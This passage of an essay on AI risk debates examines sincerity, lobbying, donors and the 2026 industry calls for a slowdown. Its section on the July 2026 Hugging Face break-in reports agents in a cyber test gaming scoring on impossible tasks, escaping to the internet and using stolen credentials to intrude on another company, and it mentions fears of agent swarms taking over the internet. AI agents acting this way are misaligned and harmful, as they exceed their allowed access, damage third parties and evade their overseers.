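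Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell do not want governments to act without evidence. They separate substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with a model, from process rules, which govern how it works, for example by making it register a model or report accidents. Ignorance can justify postponing a substantive rule, they argue, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce the missing evidence. The difference in cost matters too:

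lowest yearly risk that justifies a rule = yearly cost of the rule ÷ (loss from the catastrophe × chance that the rule prevents it)

One standard of evidence cannot suit every rule, because rules differ in their cost and in their chance of preventing a catastrophe. In an invented example, a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A reporting rule that costs $10 million a year and has a 1 per cent chance of preventing it is worth having if the yearly risk is above 0.1 per cent. A ban on new models that costs $10 billion a year and has a 50 per cent chance of preventing it is worth having only if the yearly risk is above 2 per cent. A larger loss would lower both thresholds.

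Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody knows the yearly risk of catastrophe. In a July 2024 essay, included in their list *At a glance*, they argue that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. They also think that advocates of restrictions underestimate the downsides. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a weapon under export rules and investigated a programmer for releasing it. Encryption later made online banking possible. They argue that a ban on dangerous models would need repeated tightening as training became cheaper, and could end with officials deciding what researchers may publish.

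A precaution caused harm in the Hugging Face attack. The Trump administration had made American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, those limits kept Hugging Face from using the leading American models against the intruder, so it turned to Chinese ones. But the attack began with an American laboratory's own models, and better process rules might have caught the problem earlier.

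After his veto, Newsom asked three academics to advise the state on governing frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) shared five authors with the 2024 article, including two of those with undisclosed company ties. The report counted forecasts, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence rather than repeating the call to wait, and noted that people don't need to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm.

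In their report, Bommasani and colleagues use the tobacco industry to argue for disclosure. Cigarette companies had pressed for a single mild sentence on packets, and weak federal rules then overrode stronger state ones. They use the oil industry to argue for outside checks. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute had warned that carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels, but in 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the danger. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent assessment could have helped governments act on what the companies knew. That is plausible but unproven, since governments had their own climate scientists and still moved slowly. Bommasani and colleagues also say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies.

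Its recommendations included published safety information, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers, similar to the process rules that Casper and his co-authors wanted. All three of its leaders then co-wrote a paper in *Science* with the 2024 article's authors. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites that paper. A demand for evidence is therefore a poor sign of bad faith by itself, but it looks more like a delaying tactic when the same person also opposes the rules that would produce the evidence.

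### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incidents of July 2026 gave both sides a real case to argue over. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could turn software flaws into working attacks. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that some tasks were effectively impossible, and that hundreds of agents shared discoveries and looked for other ways to score. The agents reached the internet and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers.

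Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reported that the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on the 19th. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own. The disclosed damage was limited, but Scientific American quoted Joshua Saxe, a security specialist formerly at Meta, who called the incident an inflection point because failed tests could now affect real systems.

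Many critics of the industry instead blamed OpenAI for the attack. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering would have prevented it. In her view, talk of rogue machines lets OpenAI both escape blame and advertise its product. Higgins (2026) similarly says in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI failed to restrict agents that were following a logical path to an outside server.

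Khlaaf may well be right about the negligence, but a laboratory's carelessness does not make the agents less dangerous. Loss of control is most likely when a capable system has poor safeguards. It also does not matter much whether the agents had intentions in a human sense. Baum's second paper had already answered that objection by arguing that a machine's capacity to affect the world is what counts. When readers called the attack a marketing stunt, Platformer replied that any publicity was hardly worth the risk of a model that might attack other companies.

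Other sceptics saw more cause for worry. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, wrote in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that people were right to be concerned. A month later, in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) objected to a podcaster's description of the agents as secret civilisations. He endorsed a criticism by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that testing had to improve. In September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) proposed what they called a middle ground between security specialists and AI safety researchers.

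Nvidia used the incident to argue for open models. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, it launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools. Platformer considered the alliance mostly a lobbying effort. Huang's first post on X shared a letter in which an Nvidia-led coalition said open models strengthen defence. The coalition conceded in the same letter that developers cannot control a model once they have released its weights.

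The break-in shows that agents can take serious, unauthorised actions in pursuit of a narrow goal, and that a leading laboratory can take days to notice. It is much weaker evidence that people will be unable to stop a future system, since they did stop these agents. A sceptic could accept that the July events happened and still reasonably doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe.

### Labels and subpoenas

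People who warn of catastrophe are often called "doomers". The word covers both people who think extinction is nearly certain and people who put the chance at a few per cent and want outside testing. It also suggests that their concern comes from a gloomy temperament, when they may have an argument. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, calls people who dismiss the risk "denialists" and compares some of them to climate deniers. That comparison implies a scientific consensus like the one on climate change, but experts still disagree about catastrophic AI risk.

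Sceptics also complain that journalists ignore them. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects that reporters treat people in the industry as experts and put critics in a "sceptics box". Yet the article begins by remarking that it was odd for a junior researcher's resignation from Anthropic, with a warning about superintelligence, to start such a large debate.

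In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival laboratory. One August evening, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small group campaigning for California's AI transparency bill. Calvin said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

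Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was coordinating them. Encode said that Musk did not fund it. The question had some basis for at least one recipient, the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had given $10 million in 2015. But concern about Musk's role does not explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill. Lawyers often ask for more than they need, so this is not proof of intimidation, though a small non-profit still has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena, whatever the motive. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

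### Four tests for honest doubt

Nobody can see a speaker's motives, but four questions help in judging them, whether the speaker doubts catastrophic AI risk or warns of it. Does the speaker disclose their interests? Do they apply the same standard of evidence to claims they like? Do their private and public views match? Have they named a result that would change their mind? The questions work best together, because an honest person can fail one of these tests and a careful liar can pass several.

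Andreessen published his 2023 essay on his firm's website, so readers could easily find out that he invests in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor have a smaller stake. They wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they were expanding the thesis into a book for publication in 2027, which gives them a reason not to abandon it. Kapoor's biography also lists a fellowship at Mozilla, an organisation that promotes open software.

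Andreessen is inconsistent. He asks people who fear catastrophe for a testable hypothesis, but offers none for his own predictions that AI will give every child an endlessly patient tutor and greatly speed up economic growth. Narayanan and Kapoor are fairer, because they distrust utopian forecasts as well as frightening ones. But they are less consistent when they reject estimates of extreme risk for lack of past data and then forecast decades of gradual change using evidence from other technologies.

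Comparing what cigarette makers said privately and publicly exposed them, but outsiders do not have the documents to make that comparison for any of these three. Andreessen's investments offer a slight clue to his private views. In 2024 his firm helped finance Safe Superintelligence, a company founded on the premise that making superintelligence safe is the most important technical problem of our time. But investors often back founders they disagree with, so this does not show that he privately fears AI. Narayanan's remarks in interviews match what he and Kapoor publish.

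Andreessen's view fails the last test almost by definition. If it is a category error to think that a program could decide to kill people, no experiment could count against his view, and an agent that broke into a company without being asked to would still be only code. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast would clearly be wrong if AI transformed most of the economy within a few years. Their case for resilience is harder to test, because after any successful attack they could say that governments had spent too little on defence.

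## The charge that warnings of catastrophe serve AI companies

People who warn of catastrophe have to meet the same standard of honesty as people who doubt it. Some of those giving the warnings run the companies that are building advanced AI, and critics on the left and the right suspect that these executives warn of catastrophe because doing so is profitable.

The charge combines four claims: that warnings advertise how powerful a product is, win rules that small rivals cannot afford, distract people from harm AI already does, and let companies offer technical safety research in place of duties the law might impose. The second and fourth claims partly conflict, because a company that wants rules to hold back its rivals needs strong laws, while one that offers research in place of legal duties wants weak ones. Evidence for one claim can therefore count against the other.

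Andreessen made the best-known version of the charge in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, using an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported the American ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited from it by selling illegal drink. Andreessen counts AI executives who want government licences among the bootleggers, and suspects that many people who earn a living from warnings belong there too. The comparison explains how sincere and selfish people can support the same law. Opponents of such laws can also be suspected of self-interest. Andreessen, for example, invests in start-ups that licensing could burden.

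### Advertising the product

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema magazine, December 2025) that stories about superintelligence justify enormous valuations for companies with no steady profits. Investors who think a company is building humanity's last invention may stop asking about its earnings. O'Sullivan uses this to explain why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI.

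The explanation conflates two messages, that AI will be extremely powerful and that it will be dangerous. Investors pay for the power, and a company can promise that without mentioning extinction. Altman and Amodei both made many of their promises in cheerful essays in late 2024. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compared the two essays and found that each treated very powerful AI as the next stage of history and its author's company as central to making it go well. Both essays acknowledged risks but were mostly hopeful. The study is a close reading of two texts, so it cannot show whether anyone believed them.

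Anthropic's share price offers a little evidence about this charge. The shares rose 5 per cent on 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published a long essay calling for a slowdown, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian report that cites CNBC. Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell the same day. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) linked those falls to a passage in which Amodei said that Claude was helping Anthropic replace software it had bought from others. If the essay did move prices, its claims about Claude's abilities may have mattered more than its warnings of danger. However, Anthropic had been trading for less than two weeks, and its shares were already volatile.

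Alarm also harms AI companies in ways that ordinary advertising does not. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers had come to see the industry's leaders as a serious political liability. Some warnings also reflect badly on the companies. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei named AI companies as a source of danger in a January 2026 essay, because they control data centres and could influence the many millions of people who use their products. Quartz, however, read the essay partly as a positioning statement, and such candour may well win customers' trust.

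### Burdening smaller rivals

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI who now co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, has pressed this claim hardest. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, collects his statements. In May 2025 he called loss of control a legitimate worry but said Anthropic was exaggerating it to serve an agenda. That October he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he compared the regulator Amodei wanted to the Department of Motor Vehicles, where American drivers queue for licences, and predicted that China would win while new models waited for approval.

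His economic argument is about fixed costs. Suppose a law requires audits that cost $20 million a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue is about $68 billion, so the audits would cost it 0.03 per cent of its revenue. A start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half of it on the audits. If the start-up closed, Anthropic might gain more revenue from its former customers than it spent on its own audits.

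A law can avoid favoring large AI companies by exempting small ones. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, reserves its heaviest duty for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years. Those companies would have to hire licensed outside bodies to judge whether their safety plans were adequate. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the newsletter Amuse on X, is skeptical of the bill but acknowledges that it would not put a garage start-up before a federal licensing board. The article warns that too few assessors could qualify and that growing companies could have to wait for them.

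Amodei has also asked lawmakers to exempt smaller companies behind the frontier, as Lawfare pointed out, and his latest proposals cover only companies at or near it. Sacks's objection that the plan would not work for the many small custom models used inside businesses therefore does not apply to what Amodei proposed. Congress could still write a broader law.

The claim is stronger if the threatened rivals are large. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) says the most exposed competitor is Meta, whose published models trail the best private ones by about four months. Meta would be close enough to the frontier for the rules to apply, and if they required companies to keep the weights of capable models secure, it could not comply and still publish those weights. Amodei also supports limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, which would hold back Chinese laboratories.

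Someone who sincerely feared catastrophe would also want these rules, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. The motive therefore cannot be inferred from the rules alone, though their details can help. A waiting period that bound only the leading laboratory would let followers catch up, while one that bound everyone near the frontier equally would let the leader keep its place. Amodei wants the second version, which is better for Anthropic and probably also better for safety.

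### Distraction from present harms

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, describes the AI industry's strategy of distraction as the reverse of the tobacco industry's strategy. Cigarette makers asked for more evidence of harm, and even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. AI executives instead talk about enormous future dangers, which in his view makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor. Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions.

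Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a change in official language. US government papers from 2016 and European Commission papers from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and seconds later praised the industry's voluntary rules in the United States. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. But ChatGPT came out between the earlier documents and the speech, giving officials their own reason to reconsider. The EU also adopted the act in 2024 with rules on present uses of AI such as hiring and policing.

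Kayser-Bril also points out that executives including Musk signed the March 2023 letter asking for a pause and then did not pause. That is fair criticism of Musk but weaker evidence of a plan by the industry's leaders, because Altman and Amodei did not sign the letter, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* notes.

The claim implies that people who hear about extinction should worry less about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. They registered their plans in advance, which limits the scope for picking convenient results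 afterwards.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Participants generally worried much more about immediate harms, whichever headlines they saw. The experiments are large enough to make a sizeable distraction effect on ordinary readers unlikely, but they measured only what people said after reading a few headlines. Warnings of catastrophe could still displace other work in a legislature, because its time in session is fixed and members who care about both problems may have time for only one bill.

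In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) identified four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for future AI. For each, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

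Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But they found no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase, and ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives are prominent in the debate about AI, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually minimised the danger. Companies also respond to present failures that embarrass them. Google took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in the same year that he vetoed the one on catastrophic harm.

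Swoboda and colleagues call the distraction claim largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs exist, since cleaning bias out of training data, for example, may do little to prevent a catastrophe. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, and that is a reason to check their examples with some care. They cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI as proof that governments still attend to present harms, because it covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. O'Sullivan cites the same order for the opposite conclusion, because its firmest duties applied to very large models. Both descriptions of the order are accurate, but neither critics nor defenders have shown what it would have contained if nobody had talked about extinction.

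### Safety research in place of legal duties

A company might welcome the belief that AI is dangerous if people also believe the remedy is technical. O'Sullivan complains that the industry answers political problems with better data and more audits, and that having a safety team makes rapid development seem morally acceptable. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that safety tests and methods of training models to behave well can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

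An AI laboratory could invent a test for dangerous behaviour and publish it. Officials with no test of their own might begin to cite it, and a later law might treat passing it as proof of reasonable care. A victim who sued the laboratory would then have to argue against a standard that the laboratory wrote. This could happen even if every step were honest and the test were the best one available.

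Some recent events fit this account. On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. No new law had followed by the start of December, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the risk of extinction is real, says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's transparency law and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one. He warns that any law under which companies assess their own risks will be easy to satisfy on paper.

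Anthropic's position on liability fits this charge much less well. Townhall had complained in September that Amodei's first essay did not mention the right of injured people to sue. In his November essay, he wrote that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company that wanted research to replace legal duties would be unlikely to ask to keep both lawsuits and stricter state rules. But promises in an essay are easy to make, and what Anthropic's lobbyists accept in a bill will be better evidence.

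### Who warned first, and who did not

The warnings are older than the companies. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine that could improve its own design might leave human intelligence far behind. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. None of them could have invented the idea to sell a chatbot, although people who sincerely hold a belief may later find it useful.

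Altman later softened his warnings as OpenAI became richer and regulation more likely. In November 2023 he said he did not think humanity would go extinct, and his 2024 essay mentioned disruption to jobs but not extinction. This is some evidence against the claim that he used warnings to attract investors, because he dropped them just when he was raising the largest sums. But the change also suggests that his public estimate of the danger changes with his company's needs, and he returned to warnings only after OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company.

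Leaders of the largest technology companies have mostly dismissed the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped in 2018. If raising alarm were a reliable way to make money from AI, these companies would have had good reason to do it too. However, they also sell many other things, so they may lose more from a frightened public than an AI laboratory does.

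AI companies that warn of catastrophe differ in whether they also seek rules that bind themselves. Anthropic endorsed California's transparency law in 2025, while OpenAI opposed the state's stricter bill in 2024. The charge of hypocrisy therefore fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, at least until 2026.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons on 12 September for slowing the improvement of AI. The first was that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer. The second was that the July break-in at Hugging Face made him fear that a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones available then.

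He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with help from governments, on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding them back is a much smaller commitment than slowing research, because a laboratory could keep using the abilities internally.

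The leaders spoke again on or around 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law. Companies would have to assess risks before training or using a new frontier model, as well as before selling it. Officials could block a model that failed its tests or lacked safeguards to match its abilities. Evaluators would work inside the companies, which would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help improve the next one. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

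No company has published an estimate of what a slowdown would do to its profits, so the last two columns below are inferences from each company's business.

| Company | What its leaders supported | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The legal duties and waiting period above | Keeps its place if rivals must wait too | Slower growth, with $895 billion of spending already promised |
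| OpenAI | Shared limits, with proof of safeguards before each step | Time to fix its controls, and lower spending on training | A chance to overtake Anthropic, and investors who expect fast growth |
| Google | A global pact to keep people in control of AI | Can outlast laboratories that have no other income | Sales of computing, and part of the value of its Anthropic shares |
| Microsoft | Regulation, which its head of AI called unavoidable | Business customers may trust supervised models more | Less use of costly new data centres |
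| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Holding back new abilities | Time to catch up | Income from computing it supplies to Anthropic |

Sacks answered the September essay with "go ahead". In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and needed nobody's permission to slow down. He argued that they already had good commercial reasons to do so, since a serious cyberattack by their products would expose them to huge lawsuits and customers dislike unpredictable models. If they demanded their preferred regulations first, he wrote, everyone would know they were seeking regulatory capture.

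An invented example shows why a laboratory might refuse to slow down first. Suppose two equal laboratories are racing. Any laboratory that slows down saves $3 billion on computing and gives up $1 billion in sales of better models. If it slows down alone, it also loses $10 billion of business to the other, for a net loss of $8 billion. If both slow down, neither takes the other's customers and each gains $2 billion. Each would therefore like an agreement that binds the other.

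The example holds whether or not the models are dangerous. Companies might ask for coordination out of fear or greed, so the request alone is little evidence of motive. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a cartel concerned only with profit would have no use for government inspectors with the power to stop a training run, and it would not ask to remain open to lawsuits.

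The example also explains a lawsuit that four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed in federal court in California on 18 September. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit illegally agreed to slow down, which would give paying customers less for their money. The plaintiffs date most of the coordination to 12 September but trace its beginnings to a July statement by employees of several laboratories (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

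The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). US competition law generally protects such requests, even joint ones that would hurt rivals. To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed with one another, since four executives who praise the same essay in public may each be acting alone. The plaintiffs' lawyer has himself warned that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between these companies governed its safety.

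CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety conversations. Altman said there was no need to wait for an exemption or a law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Altman's position is legally safer, and it answers part of Sacks's challenge.

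Both companies have slowed down somewhat without a law requiring it. By the time of Amodei's September essay, OpenAI had paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic later postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow. Yet both companies kept releasing frontier models, and Anthropic launched two in November.

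Anthropic is also trying out its own 14-day waiting period, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research meant to make the next one more capable. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. A company would make a small promise like this if it feared falling behind its rivals, but also if it wanted credit for restraint without giving up much.

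Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture too. Others think it is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that people cannot control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's proposals but criticises him for asserting, without explaining why, that Anthropic can build superintelligence safely. If the companies raised the alarm to get mild rules, they have also helped create demand for rules that could shut down their main business.

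### The donors behind safety advocacy

Much of the money for safety advocacy comes from people who have invested in the laboratories. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another large donor to safety groups. Tallinn led the company's first big funding round in 2021, though Townhall wrongly says that Moskovitz led it.

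Critics see METR, the evaluator Amodei recommended by name, as part of the same circle. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says METR receives some of its money from Open Philanthropy, though METR takes none from AI companies. The article also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A contract of that size would be a far more direct conflict of interest than a shared donor.

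In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*). Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Congressional offices have few technical staff and welcome free experts. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to extinction and to licensing rules that suited the leading laboratories. Such a programme can shape what officials think about even if no fellow lobbies, which makes it a possible route to epistemic capture.

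Townhall says Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy, but gives no breakdown. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety by 2023, including $46 million that year. Much of this paid for technical research and training. By comparison, four technology companies spent $50.9 million on federal lobbying alone in 2025, and investors and executives have put more than $100 million into Leading the Future. The industry is probably well ahead in direct political spending. Grants can still have a large effect for their size when few others fund policy research on a subject.

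Safety advocates reply that the rules they want would most burden the laboratories their donors invested in. The record partly supports them. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group that Open Philanthropy had funded, co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. Its support for the bill is hard to explain if the donors were funding safety groups to help the industry as a whole.

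It is less decisive about Anthropic, which asked for changes to the bill and then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Donors with Anthropic shares could fund only sincere groups and still favour those whose proposals the company can accept, just as drug companies favoured the researchers who counted heartbeats. Testing whether they do would require comparing the groups they funded with those they turned down.

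## Lobbying and its effect on AI laws

A company can call for regulation in an essay and then ask legislators to weaken the bill that would impose it. Companies usually make these requests in private, so researchers have to piece them together from interviews, news reports, disclosure forms and changes in the text of bills.

### How companies reach lawmakers

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and other AI policy specialists. They asked which channels of industry influence mattered most in the United States.

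| Channel | Interviews that named it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies frame the problem or offer officials a ready-made standard |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and trade associations make the case at meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Company money and computing power steer what researchers study |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of their models and publicise flattering uses |
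| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous executives and to engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence the coverage that officials read |

Companies can set the agenda by choosing what to argue about. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to debating the armed forces using the armed forces' own statistics. Companies also hire people who know the officials. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, moved to Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

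Most of the experts interviewed did not think companies had already captured US policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about rules designed to shut out competitors, which came up in only three interviews. This is some evidence against the claim that warnings of catastrophe are a plot against small rivals. But the sample was small, it included nobody then working for a model developer, and the United States had no frontier AI law at the time. The number of experts who mentioned a channel of influence also may not reflect how well it works.

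Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms by which companies can capture regulation, from lobbying and donations to sponsoring events and ignoring existing laws, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Attempts to shape public debate were the most common kind, followed by breaches or strained readings of laws on privacy, copyright, competition and labour.

These figures depend heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles taken from a collection that team members had built up while following the subject. It appeared in only 3 per cent of the other 75, which were Reuters stories from the months around three AI summits and the final talks on the EU's AI Act. Readers also found the mechanisms hard to recognise. Two readers working separately chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled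 their differences by discussion.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the count cannot show whether any of this changed a law. It gives equal weight to stories about failed and successful lobbying campaigns.

Companies also supply many of the experts who testify publicly before legislators. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. However, the last hearing featured former insiders who criticised the companies they had left.

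### What the companies spend

From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on lobbying the US federal government, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods. By POGO's count, each company spent more that quarter than in any other on record, and their combined spending had risen 61 per cent in a year.

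Older technology companies spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). In the first half of the year, 11 of the largest companies and their main trade associations spent $41 million, up 8 per cent from a year earlier (Issue One, *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington*, 2026). Six companies paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress (Issue One, *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than 226000 per day*, 2026).

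Technology companies and their associations spend about €151 million a year on lobbying in the European Union, a third more than two years earlier, according to a 2025 count by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Wei and colleagues cite another count, which found that 77 per cent of the registered meetings senior European Commission members held on AI in 2023 were with the industry.

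All these totals include lobbying on other subjects. Anthropic's latest US filing covers children's online safety, chip exports and household electricity bills as well as AI rules. US filings also list the bills a company discussed, but not its position on them. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, partly on AI safety standards. The filing doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted those standards to be strict or lax.

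Anthropic supports binding rules for frontier models and spends more on lobbying than OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore oversimplified when he told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. The sums are tiny for these companies. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $1 on lobbying for every $8,000 of revenue.

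### Three arguments against regulation

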